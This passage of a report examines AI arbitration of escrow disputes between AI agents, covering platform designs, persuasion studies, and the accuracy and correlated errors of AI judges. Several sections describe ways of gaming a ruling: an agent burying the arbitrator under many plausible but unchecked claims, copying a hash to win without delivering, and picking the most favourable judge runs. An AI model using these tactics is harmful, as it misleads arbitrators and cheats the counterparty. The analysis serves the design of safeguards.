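a(1 − c) + (1 − a)s.

If 10% of drafts are wrong and the arbitrator spoils 1% of the correct ones, an attentive arbitrator who catches 80% of the mistakes reduces the error rate to 2.9%. One who catches only 13.6% reduces it to 9.5%, which hardly justifies an arbitrator's fee. If that arbitrator also spoiled 2% of the correct drafts instead of 1%, the error rate would be 10.4%, slightly worse than with no review. The 10%, 80%, 1% and 2% figures are assumptions.

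Arbitrators who change 3% of draft rulings may be reviewing excellent work or missing most of the errors, and the rate of changes alone isn't enough to tell which. The institution could find out by giving arbitrators mock cases with deliberate mistakes in the drafts, such as a miscalculated refund or an ignored contract clause. It could also have other arbitrators decide the same cases without a draft. If those who saw a faulty draft reached its conclusion much more often than those who didn't, the draft would be influencing the ruling.

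A platform for agent disputes could adapt a less demanding safeguard from this test by having the arbitrator record a provisional ruling before opening the draft. The arbitrator would have to read the file first, which would reduce the savings from using a draft. In a dispute as short as the one over the mailing list, the extra reading might take only a few minutes.

### When AI agents argue the case

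Human arbitrators also have to read what the parties submit, and AI agents will write much of it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities tested how persuasive such writing can be in their 2026 preprint, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a human or an AI system without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The AI systems moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary participants did and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants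 could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI system raised donations by 21 pence on average, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

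A provider's agent could exploit this weakness by sending the arbitrator forty plausible claims about address databases and industry error rates. An arbitrator with four hours and a queue of other cases might check only three or four of the claims.

The experiments don't show that this would work, because none of the participants acted as an arbitrator. They gave opinions on public policy, with no file to inspect, no order to interpret and no duty to explain a decision. Each participant also heard from only one persuader at a time, whereas an arbitrator hears both sides. If both sides use capable agents, each can expose the other's false claims, but the two agents might also overwhelm the arbitrator with twice as much material. An agent with a better model could have an advantage over an agent with a cheaper one, but the study compared AI only with humans.

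Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading helps little in an escrow dispute, because the arbitrator rules within hours or days and the contract then pays out.

The results suggest some simple precautions. A platform could limit each side to 500 words and require every factual claim to cite a particular record that the arbitrator can check. The AI lost its advantage when the researchers limited both how much it could write and how fast, so the experiment can't show whether a word limit alone would be enough. A strict limit could also hurt a party with an honest but complicated case, so the arbitrator should be able to ask for more.

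## How does an AI arbitrator reach a ruling?

An AI arbitrator is a language model with ordinary software around it. The software collects the order, the delivered work and each side's account, and puts them into a prompt that requests a ruling in a fixed format. It then parses the model's answer and has the escrow contract release, refund or split the payment. Two systems built on the same model can rule differently on the same dispute, because the software controls what goes into the prompt, how often the model runs, and what happens when its answers conflict.

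### One model and one contract

The simplest design calls one model once. Abba Baba (2026), a marketplace where agents hire one another, has published the steps of such a system. If the mailing list client complained there, the platform would freeze the $400 and wait five seconds for both sides to submit evidence. Its software decides the case without a model if the provider delivered nothing, or if the delivery was on time and the hash of the delivery matches the hash of the agreed criteria.

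If the parties disagree about quality or their evidence conflicts, the software sends the case to Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The model recommends a full refund, full payment or a percentage split, with reasons, and the contract moves the money accordingly. If the model is unavailable or its confidence is too low, a platform administrator decides instead.

Abba Baba doesn't explain how a delivery can match the criteria. The hash of a finished mailing list can't equal the hash of an order the parties wrote before the list existed. If the software only compares the two values, a provider could copy the order's hash into its delivery record and win without doing the work.

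The complaint about 600 bad addresses would go to the model, which might not have access to the list because agents can encrypt their deliveries so that the platform can't read them. Unless one side submits a readable copy, the model has to rule based on two descriptions and some hashes.

Five seconds is enough for an agent that has prepared its evidence, but not for an employee or an agent that didn't expect the complaint. By default, the client has five minutes to open a dispute, though the parties can agree on a longer period, such as 72 hours. The company claims that a whole dispute, from evidence to payment, fits within those five minutes, but it gives no measured times or error rates.

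Disputes also affect an agent's score, which limits the size of the jobs it can take. Winning adds one point, losing subtracts three, and a split changes neither side's score. Leaving splits aside, an agent loses points on average unless it wins at least three quarters of its disputes, so a client with a 60% chance of a full refund may decide not to file a dispute.

The parties must trust the company to run the model and pass on its answer. The contract receives the same instruction whether the model or an administrator decided. In an earlier version, five randomly chosen agents voted over 48 hours. Abba Baba dropped the vote as slow and open to collusion, and asserts, without giving figures, that the vote produced no better outcomes than a single AI verdict. In February 2026, the contracts ran on a test network, where tokens have no real value.

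### How GenLayer's validators agree

A panel of AI judges, like the one in ADRP, doesn't rely on one model's answer, but someone still has to run the panel. GenLayer, a blockchain in its testing phase, divides that work among separate operators called validators, each of which chooses its own language model. A developer writes a contract that includes a question for the models, such as whether the provider of a mailing list should get the $400.

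According to GenLayer, one validator acts as leader, runs the contract with its own model and proposes a result. The other validators run the contract themselves and submit encrypted votes on the leader's result. The leader then reveals the data behind its proposal, and the validators reveal their votes. If a majority agrees, the network accepts the result and opens a period for appeals. If not, another leader may try, or the network marks the case "Undetermined". An escrow contract would need a default rule for undetermined cases.

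Language models rarely produce the same text twice, so the developer has to define when two results count as equivalent. In GenLayer, the developer can require identical outputs, set criteria by which a language model compares them, or write a comparison rule in code. In GenLayer's sample contract, a wizard decides whether to give an adventurer a gold coin. Each validator puts the same question to its own model and compares only the yes-or-no decision, so two validators can agree for different reasons.

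A looser comparison gives the leader more influence. Suppose the contract requires a refund amount and each validator accepts any figure within $20 of its own. If every other validator's model outputs $40, the leader can propose anything from $20 to $60 and win the vote. Requiring identical amounts would remove that freedom, but the panel might never agree, because one model could output $24 and another $25.

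### Appeals, panel sizes and test tokens

Anyone can appeal an accepted result by posting a bond before the appeal period ends. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, a new group of validators first decides whether the case should be reconsidered. If so, a new leader proposes a result, and the original and new validators vote on it together. Each further appeal doubles the number of validators until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part. Appellants receive a reward if they succeed and may lose the bond if they fail. The page doesn't give the size of the bond, so we can't calculate when appealing a $400 dispute would be worth the cost.

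Someone must also pay for the extra computing. The person who submitted the case can set money aside for this in advance, and anyone else can contribute. If they don't provide enough between them, the network may not process the appeal.

Published descriptions of GenLayer's validator panels are not fully consistent. An older page, GenLayer's *Optimistic Consensus Mechanism*, gives five randomly selected validators per case and lets developers change the number. A news report, *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer*, also gives five, but says the number rises to eleven on appeal. Eleven matches Kleros's rule of twice the previous panel plus one, whereas doubling would give ten. The news report also describes the eleven as another set of validators, while the appeals page adds new validators to the old ones. The difference matters because validators who have already voted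 for a result may be less willing to overturn it.

GenLayer justifies the panel with Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes that applies when each judge is right more than half the time and the judges' mistakes are independent. On GenLayer's first test network, many validators used free models from a few partner companies, and GenLayer called their choice of model "trivial" because no real contracts were running. A second test network, Bradbury, focuses on the choice of model. It had launched by 26 March 2026, when the infrastructure company Stakely described it as the next step towards a main network.

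In June 2026, the validators were not yet deciding who got real money. GenLayer's *Networks* listed two test networks and two development environments, all of which give out free tokens. The company's roadmap places another test network and final security audits before the main launch. However, GenLayer reports there that some projects already use its Studio in production. Studio is a centralised simulation of the network, so those projects lack the separate operators that are supposed to make the rulings trustworthy.

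### Circle's plan for Arc

Circle, the company behind USDC and the Refund Protocol, has not yet built the arbitration system, but it already has a network that carries real money. The Block's *Circle launches Arc mainnet with BlackRock and Visa among validators* (2026) reports that Circle opened the Arc blockchain to the public on 16 September 2026. Users pay its fees in USDC, and transfers become final in less than a second.

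In an interview published on 17 October, Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, outlined a system for disputes over work by AI agents. AI jurors or arbitrators would assess the work alongside human arbitrators before the system released any payment, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026). Allaire also mentioned security and staking mechanisms. He didn't present the system as available, and the report doesn't specify panel sizes, fees or when a human would hear a case.

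Circle later launched a managed payments service, expanded its AI agent marketplace, and outlined a planned agent sector for Arc, all on 6 November, according to EconoTimes' *Circle Launches Managed Payments and Expands AI Agent Marketplace* (2026). These help agents find and pay for services, but they don't settle disputes.

### Fixing the procedure before work starts

On GenLayer, each validator chooses its own model. *RFC* (2026), a proposal that adpoe posted on the Ethereum Magicians forum, instead has the client and provider choose everything in advance. They do this in a Procedure Manifest, a file attached to the contract that specifies exactly how an AI judge will decide any dispute. A contract with an incomplete manifest can't use the system, and both parties can find this out before they sign.

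The scheme can be compared to a procedure in Roman law. A magistrate wrote down the exact question in a case, the name of a private judge whom both sides accepted, a cap on damages, and a default rule. The judge then ruled within those terms. The comparison rests on only a Wikipedia-level knowledge of the history, but it shows how little freedom the arbitrator should have.

For the mailing list, the two agents might fill in a manifest like this.

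| What the parties fix | Possible entry for the $400 job |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Delivery by day five; no duplicates under a written matching rule; few enough address errors for a commercial mailing |
| Judges | Three named models, with exact prompts and five runs each |
| Counting rule | How to turn fifteen answers into one verdict |
| Evidence | The order, the file, and an error count from a named postal database |
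| Default rule and burden of proof | The provider must show that it met each requirement |
| Remedy | $400 to the provider if it meets every requirement, otherwise a refund |

Either party can run the judges before starting a dispute. If the client gets a clear pass, it has little reason to complain. The provider can also test the list before delivery and correct it if it fails. The manifest can therefore serve as an acceptance test that both sides agreed to, with arbitration available if either refuses to accept the result.

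### How the same votes could pay or refund

Another forum member, chugarchugarr, found a gap in the first draft of the counting rule by applying it to the draft's sample manifest for a website. Three judges assess each of five requirements five times. Each run produces a pass or a fail and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The majority of a judge's runs determines that judge's vote, and the majority of the judges determines whether the website meets the requirement. If the confidence is below 0.7, a default rule favours the client. The requirements are worth 25, 20, 25, 20 and 10 points, and the provider needs 80 points to get paid.

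Suppose the website meets the last four requirements, which are worth 75 points. The payment then depends on the first requirement, for which chugarchugarr invented these votes.

| Judge | Five runs, with confidence scores | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass 0.99, pass 0.99, pass 0.69, fail 0.69, fail 0.69 | Pass |
| 2 | Five passes, all 0.99 | Pass |
| 3 | Five fails, all 0.99 | Fail |

Judges 2 and 3 cancel each other out, so Judge 1 has the deciding vote. Whether that vote counts depends on the judge's overall confidence. The mean of the five scores is

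(0.99 + 0.99 + 0.69 + 0.69 + 0.69) / 5 = 0.81.

This is above 0.7, so the vote counts. The website meets the requirement by two votes to one and scores 100 points, so the contract pays the provider. The median, the middle score of the five, is 0.69, which is below 0.7, so the default rule applies. The website then scores only 75 points, and the client gets a refund.

The first draft set the 0.7 threshold but did not specify how to combine five scores into one. Two developers could both follow the draft correctly and still build systems that, given the same votes, send the money to opposite parties.

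Choosing between the mean and the median would not have closed the gap completely. Both calculations above mix confidence in a pass with confidence in a fail, so a run that was 69% sure the website had failed adds to the confidence in a pass. If a developer counted only the three passing runs, the median would be 0.99 and the provider would get paid. The example shows that naming the models and fixing the prompts isn't enough to determine the result, but the votes are fictional, so it can't show how often real judges would come this close to the threshold.

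### When the judges disagree

The proposal's author accepted the criticism and, on 14 September 2026, published for review a revision in which confidence scores no longer affect the outcome. A contributor who had used a language model to accept or reject deliveries supported the change because the model had reported 0.9 confidence in verdicts that it reversed on the next run.

The revised rule uses only the votes. The parties set how many dissenting runs they will tolerate from each judge, and all the judges must then agree. If they don't, the verdict on that requirement is "unresolved", and the party with the burden of proof loses the point. An answer in the wrong format counts as an unresolved run, which removes the choice of how leniently to read unclear answers. In tests by Sun and colleagues, more lenient reading turned some refunds into payments.

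In the website example, Judge 2 finds that the website meets the requirement and Judge 3 finds that it doesn't, so the verdict is unresolved no matter how Judge 1's scores are combined. If the provider has the burden of proof, the website scores 75 points and the client gets a refund. If the client has the burden, the website scores 100 and the provider gets paid.

Recording a split panel as "unresolved" is also more accurate. A refund after a split means that the judges couldn't agree and the parties had chosen a refund for such cases, not that the provider did bad work. That difference matters to an agent deciding whether to hire the provider later. ERC-8183 has no unresolved state, so an evaluator using a manifest would have to publish separately that the panel split. Otherwise, the job would look like any other rejection.

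Requiring unanimity gives the burden of proof a lot of influence. If each of three judges is right about a requirement 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three will be right about 73% of the time (0.9³) and all three will be wrong 0.1% of the time. In the other 27% of cases the judges disagree, and the burden of proof decides the result.

| Rule | Good work passes | Bad work fails |
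|---|---|---|
| Majority of three | 97% | 97% |
| Unanimous, burden on provider | 73% | 99.9% |
| Unanimous, burden on client | 99.9% | 73% |

With the burden on the provider, good work would fail a requirement more than a quarter of the time. Moving the burden to the client would let bad work pass just as often. The revision therefore advises parties to negotiate the burden as carefully as the price. If the judges tend to make the same mistakes, they will disagree less often, but some of their unanimous verdicts will be wrong.

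The author now claims only that a valid manifest is complete and that software can carry it out. The manifest may still be unfair, because two agents can agree to a poor scoring guide or a one-sided burden. The published test software checks that the same recorded votes always lead to the same payment. It doesn't call a language model, so it provides no evidence about how well the judges would decide.

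### Choosing the best five of twenty runs

Someone has to run the judges and report their answers. A forum member asked what would stop that person from running a judge twenty times and submitting only the five most favourable answers. Each answer would be genuine, and the number submitted would match the manifest.

Someone who can choose which runs to present could change many results. Suppose a judge passes the mailing list in only one run out of five. If it is run five times and every result is reported, a majority of the runs will pass the list about 6% of the time. Someone who could pick five runs from twenty would need at least three passes to present a three-to-two majority, and would get them about 79% of the time.

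As a remedy, the author proposes giving every permitted run an identification number before any judge starts, but the revision does not yet include this. The number is a hash of the manifest and the details of the dispute, the requirement, the judge and the run. An answer counts only if it is tied to an unused number. A completed verdict uses up its number, and only a technical failure, such as a lost connection, allows another attempt.

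The discussion on *RFC* exposed two weaknesses in this plan. If the company hosting the model signed two different answers for the same number, the person running the judge could submit the more favourable one. That person could also hide an unfavourable answer by reporting a lost connection. To prevent both, the host would have to refuse repeat requests and itself certify whether a run had produced a result.

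Running a model more than once is pointless if it always gives the same answer. Gensyn, a company whose AI models settle prediction markets, claims in Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* that its software produces identical results on any supported hardware, with a receipt that lets anyone rerun the decision. Its main network opened on 22 April 2026, and Herald Business' *젠신, 메인넷 출시…AI 정보 시장 플랫폼 ‘델파이’ 운영 개시* reports that whoever creates a market names the model that will settle it. An escrow contract could use the same method to catch a false report of the model's answer, but rerunning the model would not reveal a mistaken answer because it would make the same mistake again.

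### The $400 job under a manifest

The mailing list is too long to give to each judge in full. At an assumed 30 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) per record, 10,000 records come to 300,000 tokens, or 4.5 million over fifteen runs. The parties would do better to give the judges the error count and a random sample of records. Whoever prepares that material can influence the ruling, for example by leaving out the worst addresses. The revised manifest must therefore specify the exact program that prepares the evidence, and the original file stays available for checking.

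Suppose the judges learn that 6% of the addresses are wrong and have to decide whether this is acceptable for a commercial mailing. Two of them accept the provider's argument and pass the list in all five runs. The third sides with the client and fails it in all five. The verdict is unresolved, and the sample manifest puts the burden on the provider, so the client gets the whole $400 back even though two of the three judges favoured the provider.

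The agents could have avoided this by specifying a 2% error limit that software could check. Having to fill in a manifest gives them a reason to discuss such a limit before work starts, but the format also accepts a vague requirement, and the burden of proof then decides whatever the requirement leaves unclear.

The two agents could also choose a smaller remedy, such as a $24 refund, if their escrow contract can split a payment. But a manifest can't yet require the money to be split whenever the judges disagree. So far, the revision supports only one way to handle an unresolved verdict, which is to rule against the party with the burden of proof. It reserves three others, but a manifest that names one of them is invalid. The agents would therefore have to choose in advance which of them loses the full $400 if the panel splits.

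## How reliable is an AI judge, and do more judges help?

If AI judges were nearly always right, they would rarely disagree with each other, and the burden of proof would seldom matter. No published study appears to have tested them on real escrow disputes between agents. The evidence comes from disputed bets, professional work and legal questions, and it concerns mistakes judges made when nobody was trying to fool them.

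### Disputed bets on Polymarket

Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, ran the test closest to a dispute over money. They collected 259 Polymarket questions that users had disputed and UMA had since settled, and asked five language models with web access for the correct answer. Each model answered each question three times, and its majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA on 232 questions (89.6%), Qwen Max on 231 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 228. GPT-4o agreed on 78%, and its web-search version on 71%.

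These scores are hard to interpret because Wen and colleagues don't report what share of the questions ended in "No". If 80% did, a program that always answered "No" would have scored 80%. The researchers told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but a web search could still have turned up the result. UMA's answer may also be wrong, since some of its voters bet on the questions they decide, so a model's correct answer could be marked as an error.

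The repeated runs show that a consistent judge isn't necessarily a correct one. Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times on 249 questions but disagreed with UMA on 28, so on at least 18 questions it disagreed with UMA in all three runs.

### Checking delivered work

How well an AI judge agrees with experts depends heavily on how precisely the standard is written. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna to check reports, spreadsheets and slide decks against detailed criteria written by professionals. Three experts independently checked one piece of work for each of 50 tasks. *GDPval* (2025) set a looser task, in which experts and a specially trained grading model chose the better of two pieces of work. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compared human and automated scores for open-ended business cases. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested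 many models on 1,994 items that three people had each graded.

| Study | Task | AI judge's agreement with humans | Humans' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Does the work meet each written criterion? | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| *GDPval* | Which piece of work is better? | 66% | 71% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Score an open-ended case | 40% of scores within ten points | 46.7% of scores within ten points |
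| *Judge's Verdict* | Grade an item | Kappa of about 0.80 for the 27 best models | Kappa of 0.80 |

Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

In the study by Singh and colleagues, each criterion gave the expected value or property, so the judge mostly compared a file with a known answer. *GDPval* required judgments of overall quality, on which the experts disagreed with each other 29% of the time and took more than an hour per comparison on average. The mailing list dispute could resemble either task, depending on whether the order set an error limit.

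Small error rates add up when a job has many requirements. Luna wrongly passed 7.1% of the criteria that the experts failed, and wrongly failed 2.1% of those they passed. Suppose a provider must meet five requirements and the judge's mistakes are independent. Work that meets all five would then fail about 10% of the time (1 − 0.979⁵), and work with a single defect would pass about 6.5% of the time (0.071 × 0.979⁴). With 71 requirements, the average in the benchmark, work that meets them all would fail 78% of the time. A single mistake is less likely to change the outcome under a points threshold than under a rule that every requirement must pass. The true error rates in ordinary jobs may differ, because the researchers selected the more important criteria and balanced passes against failures.

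### Judging legal cases

AI judges have done well on legal questions with a clear rule. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had put to 31 US federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy didn't, whereas sympathy had some influence on the human judges. In another experiment, about which jurisdiction's law applied to a case, AI models made no mistakes, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes wrong, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

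Posner doesn't conclude that AI should replace judges. He points out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and he doubts that the reasons a model gives are what produced its decision. Applying rules rigidly may suit a small escrow dispute with a written error limit, but it doesn't help when the order sets no limit.

AI judges do much worse on close questions. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three models on real cases that had split the judges, calling each model 10,000 times. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 chose the winning party slightly more than half the time, and Gemini 1.5 did worse. The paper argues that a good model should only slightly exceed 50% on such cases, because experts disagree about them too. Newer models might do better, but the highest accuracy they could reach would still be low.

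Several studies have also used one model to grade another's legal writing. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models took the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Human examiners found their legal reasoning accurate less than 40% of the time, and a model's grades differed substantially from the examiners'. *AppellateGen* (2026) compared a model grader with four legal experts on 50 appeal cases and found a kappa of 0.45 for the predicted outcome. The paper calls this substantial agreement, although it is moderate on the usual scale.

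*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human-rights cases, found that three AI judges ranked the experimental conditions in the same order but shared a pattern of judgment that differed from the human annotators'. It also found almost no correlation between how comprehensive a model's reasoning was and whether the model predicted the right outcome (0.08 over 60 examples). A long, careful-looking ruling is therefore weak evidence that the money went to the right party.

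### Leniency, position, length and self-preference

Some mistakes consistently favour one side. Luna passed bad work more readily than it failed good work, so its errors favoured whoever did the work. The automated grader in the business-case study was on average 6.4 percentage points more lenient than the human graders. If a provider needed 80 points to get paid, that difference could release the money for work a person would score at 75.

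The order in which a judge reads the material can also affect its verdict. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers compare pairs of answers. All nine leaned towards the answer labelled A, despite a prompt meant to prevent this. An arbitration platform that always put the client's statement first might create a similar lean, though nobody seems to have measured its size in a dispute. The platform could run each judge twice, swapping the order of the statements, and treat a changed verdict as unresolved.

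AI judges may also prefer longer answers, which is one reason *AppellateGen* had experts check its grader. That check didn't isolate the effect of length. A platform could measure that effect by padding one party's statement without adding facts, then counting how many rulings change.

Self-preference would matter if the judge came from the same developer as one party's model. Singh and colleagues saw no sign of it, because OpenAI's Luna ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra last of four models. But Astra might have scored even lower with an impartial judge. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) used an older Claude model to grade long healthcare and finance tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 came first, leading Astra by 13.1 points in healthcare but only 2.4 in finance. Neither ranking can measure self-preference, because the models may differ in ability. A proper test would have human experts and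 judges from both developers grade the same files.

### Why the same evidence can produce a different ruling

An AI judge can produce different rulings from identical evidence, even when its temperature is set to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at zero the model always takes the most likely one. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* described sending a Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 responses included 80 different texts. All were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

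The cause is how computers round numbers. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives zero, because the computer loses the 0.1 in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes users' requests in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the server adds numbers. When two next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text may then differ.

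Engineers can keep the order of the additions the same for every batch size. With that change, all 1,000 texts were identical. But it also slows the model down. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, an open-source program for running models. A platform that rents a model from its developer usually can't switch this on itself.

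An AI judge can word its response differently and still reach the same ruling. One contributor to the *RFC* thread on Procedure Manifests reported that an AI review system's confidence and the number of problems it found changed more readily across reruns than its decision to approve or reject.

The contributor who had used a model to accept or reject deliveries ran a fixed version at temperature zero, yet about 4% of the verdicts changed on a rerun, mostly in borderline cases where the provider had half met a requirement. This is an anecdote, and the contributor gives neither the model's name nor the number of cases. If this is typical, instability would be much more common in disputes, because parties seldom argue over clear cases. For example, if clients disputed one delivery in ten and all the unstable verdicts fell among those, 40% of disputed cases could come out differently on a second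 run.

### What stated confidence is worth

A judge is well calibrated if about 90% of the rulings in which it reports 90% confidence are right. Some designs, such as Abba Baba's, depend on good calibration. The confident reversals in the deliveries anecdote give some reason to doubt that AI judges have it. Kohli also cites Jiang and colleagues (2025), who found AI judges poorly calibrated on questions where human annotators disagree. Disputes over interpretation are likely to be questions of this kind.

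Stated confidence may still be useful once a platform has tested it. Kohli describes Trust or Escalate, a method that uses one model's confidence to decide when to ask a human, with a mathematical guarantee about agreement with people. More simply, a platform could have humans review 100 rulings in which its judge reported 90% confidence. A well-calibrated judge would be wrong in about ten. If reviewers found 20 mistakes, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference, and the platform should stop treating 90% as safe. It would have to repeat the check on disputed cases, because good calibration on easy deliveries may not carry over.

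### When the named model is retired

A contract may name a judge that no longer exists when a dispute arises. The contributor who told the deliveries anecdote gives the example of a model that disappears nine months after the parties sign. The dispute then has no judge, or somebody quietly substitutes another one. The September revision of the manifest proposal added a rule on keeping judges available. Parties can also name a backup before work starts, either a successor model or a human arbitrator. A one-week job like the mailing list is unlikely to need one, but a long contract or a widely used order template might.

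A successor model may have a different error rate and calibration, even if it comes from the same developer, so a platform should run the old and new models on the same past disputes before switching. A hosted model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same, because a developer can change the software or instructions around it.

The parties could instead name an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and keep, but they might lose accuracy. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), five small open-weight models picked the better of two answers 66% of the time on average. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% on the same pairs. Larger open-weight models would probably do better than the small ones.

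### What a panel adds in theory

If each judge is right with probability p and the judges' mistakes are independent, the majority of an odd number n of judges is right with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

The table shows the result for judges who are right 80% of the time, both when they are fully independent and when they act as a single judge on 60% of cases. The last column covers hard cases on which each judge is right only 40% of the time.

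| Judges | Independent, each right 80% | One shared vote on 60% of cases | Independent, each right 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 40% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 35% |
| 5 | 94% | 86% | 32% |
| 11 | 99% | 88% | 25% |

A panel's majority vote quickly becomes more accurate as independent judges are added, and GenLayer relies on this result to justify its validator panels. But suppose each judge is right 80% of the time, and all the judges cast the same vote in 60% of disputes and vote independently in the rest. The panel's accuracy is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × P(n), where P(n) is the accuracy of a majority vote among n independent judges. Because P(n) can't exceed 1, such a panel can't be right more than 88% of the time, and going from five judges to eleven adds less than two percentage points.

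On the hard cases, adding judges makes the result worse, because the majority is more likely than any single judge to settle on the common mistake. Average accuracy may not show this. Suppose judges are right 90% of the time on four fifths of disputes and 40% of the time on the hard fifth. Their average accuracy is 80%, but a majority vote of eleven independent judges would be right only about 85% of the time, and nearly all its mistakes would be on the hard disputes.

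### How often models make the same mistake

Error correlation measures how much two judges tend to be wrong on the same cases. It is 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if they are always wrong together. Two independent judges who are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in about 0.6% of cases. With an error correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong in about 4.8%.

Researchers often convert the average correlation r among n judges into a number of effective votes:

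effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Kohli measured r by asking the nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and comparing their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Hossain and colleagues used pairs of answers where the preferred one was already known. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured r for 21 combinations of model and prompt that checked labels for e-commerce data.

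| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open-weight models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |

At a correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6 effective votes. Hossain and colleagues caution that this figure describes lost information and doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be. In their tests, on one set of questions, the three leading models averaged 92% accuracy and their majority reached 93%. On a set about safety, they averaged 71% and their majority reached 68%.

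Better models seem to share more of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern in data that included one set of 349 models. Models from different developers also share mistakes. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the leading models had an average correlation of 0.42 across developers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. Kohli's most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers. *SynthAVE*, however, did find a benefit from variety, with a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them. Naming three judges from three companies in a manifest is therefore sensible, but the parties shouldn't expect three independent opinions.

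### When one judge beats the panel

Kohli's panel of nine was right 72.0% of the time on one set of questions, and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar gap between the majority of 15 models (84.3%) and the best one (90.5%). For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The *SynthAVE* panel, by contrast, outperformed every individual judge.

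A panel can be less accurate than its best member because weaker judges can outvote a better one. Weighting the votes by past accuracy hardly helped in Kohli's tests. Using the best judge alone avoids this problem, but a platform can identify that judge only by testing candidates on disputes with known answers. If it has no such disputes, a small panel at least protects it from relying entirely on an unusually bad judge.

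Mixing different kinds of judge may help more than adding similar ones. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight models was only 0.07. A combined panel of eleven had 3.8 effective votes and the best majority accuracy on the safety questions (71%), although the three leading models alone did better on the other set of questions. Human judgement seems to vary more. Kohli estimates that ten human votes are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice as many as the nine models provided.

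Disagreement within a panel can still show which cases need a human. Kohli's nine judges were wrong on 9.1% of the questions they answered unanimously, whereas independent judges would almost never have been wrong on such questions. When the nine disagreed, the majority was wrong 36.9% of the time, close to the 35% assumed earlier for a divided panel. A human reviewer who costs $30 more and errs in 15% of those cases would be worth the cost for disputes above about $137. But sending every split to a human would have referred 68% of the questions and still missed the unanimous mistakes.

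### A judge weaker than the agents before it

Agents will often be more capable than the judge that hears their dispute, because small models are cheaper and new agents keep arriving. This matters less if the judge only has to check an answer. In the *DAYJOB* benchmark, GPT-6 Luna completed none of the healthcare tasks and 2.3% of the finance tasks to the required standard, while Claude Opus 5.5 completed 24.7% and 23.9%. Yet Luna matched experts on 96.2% of criteria in the study by Singh and colleagues. The experts had already put the correct values into those criteria, so Luna didn't need to work them out.

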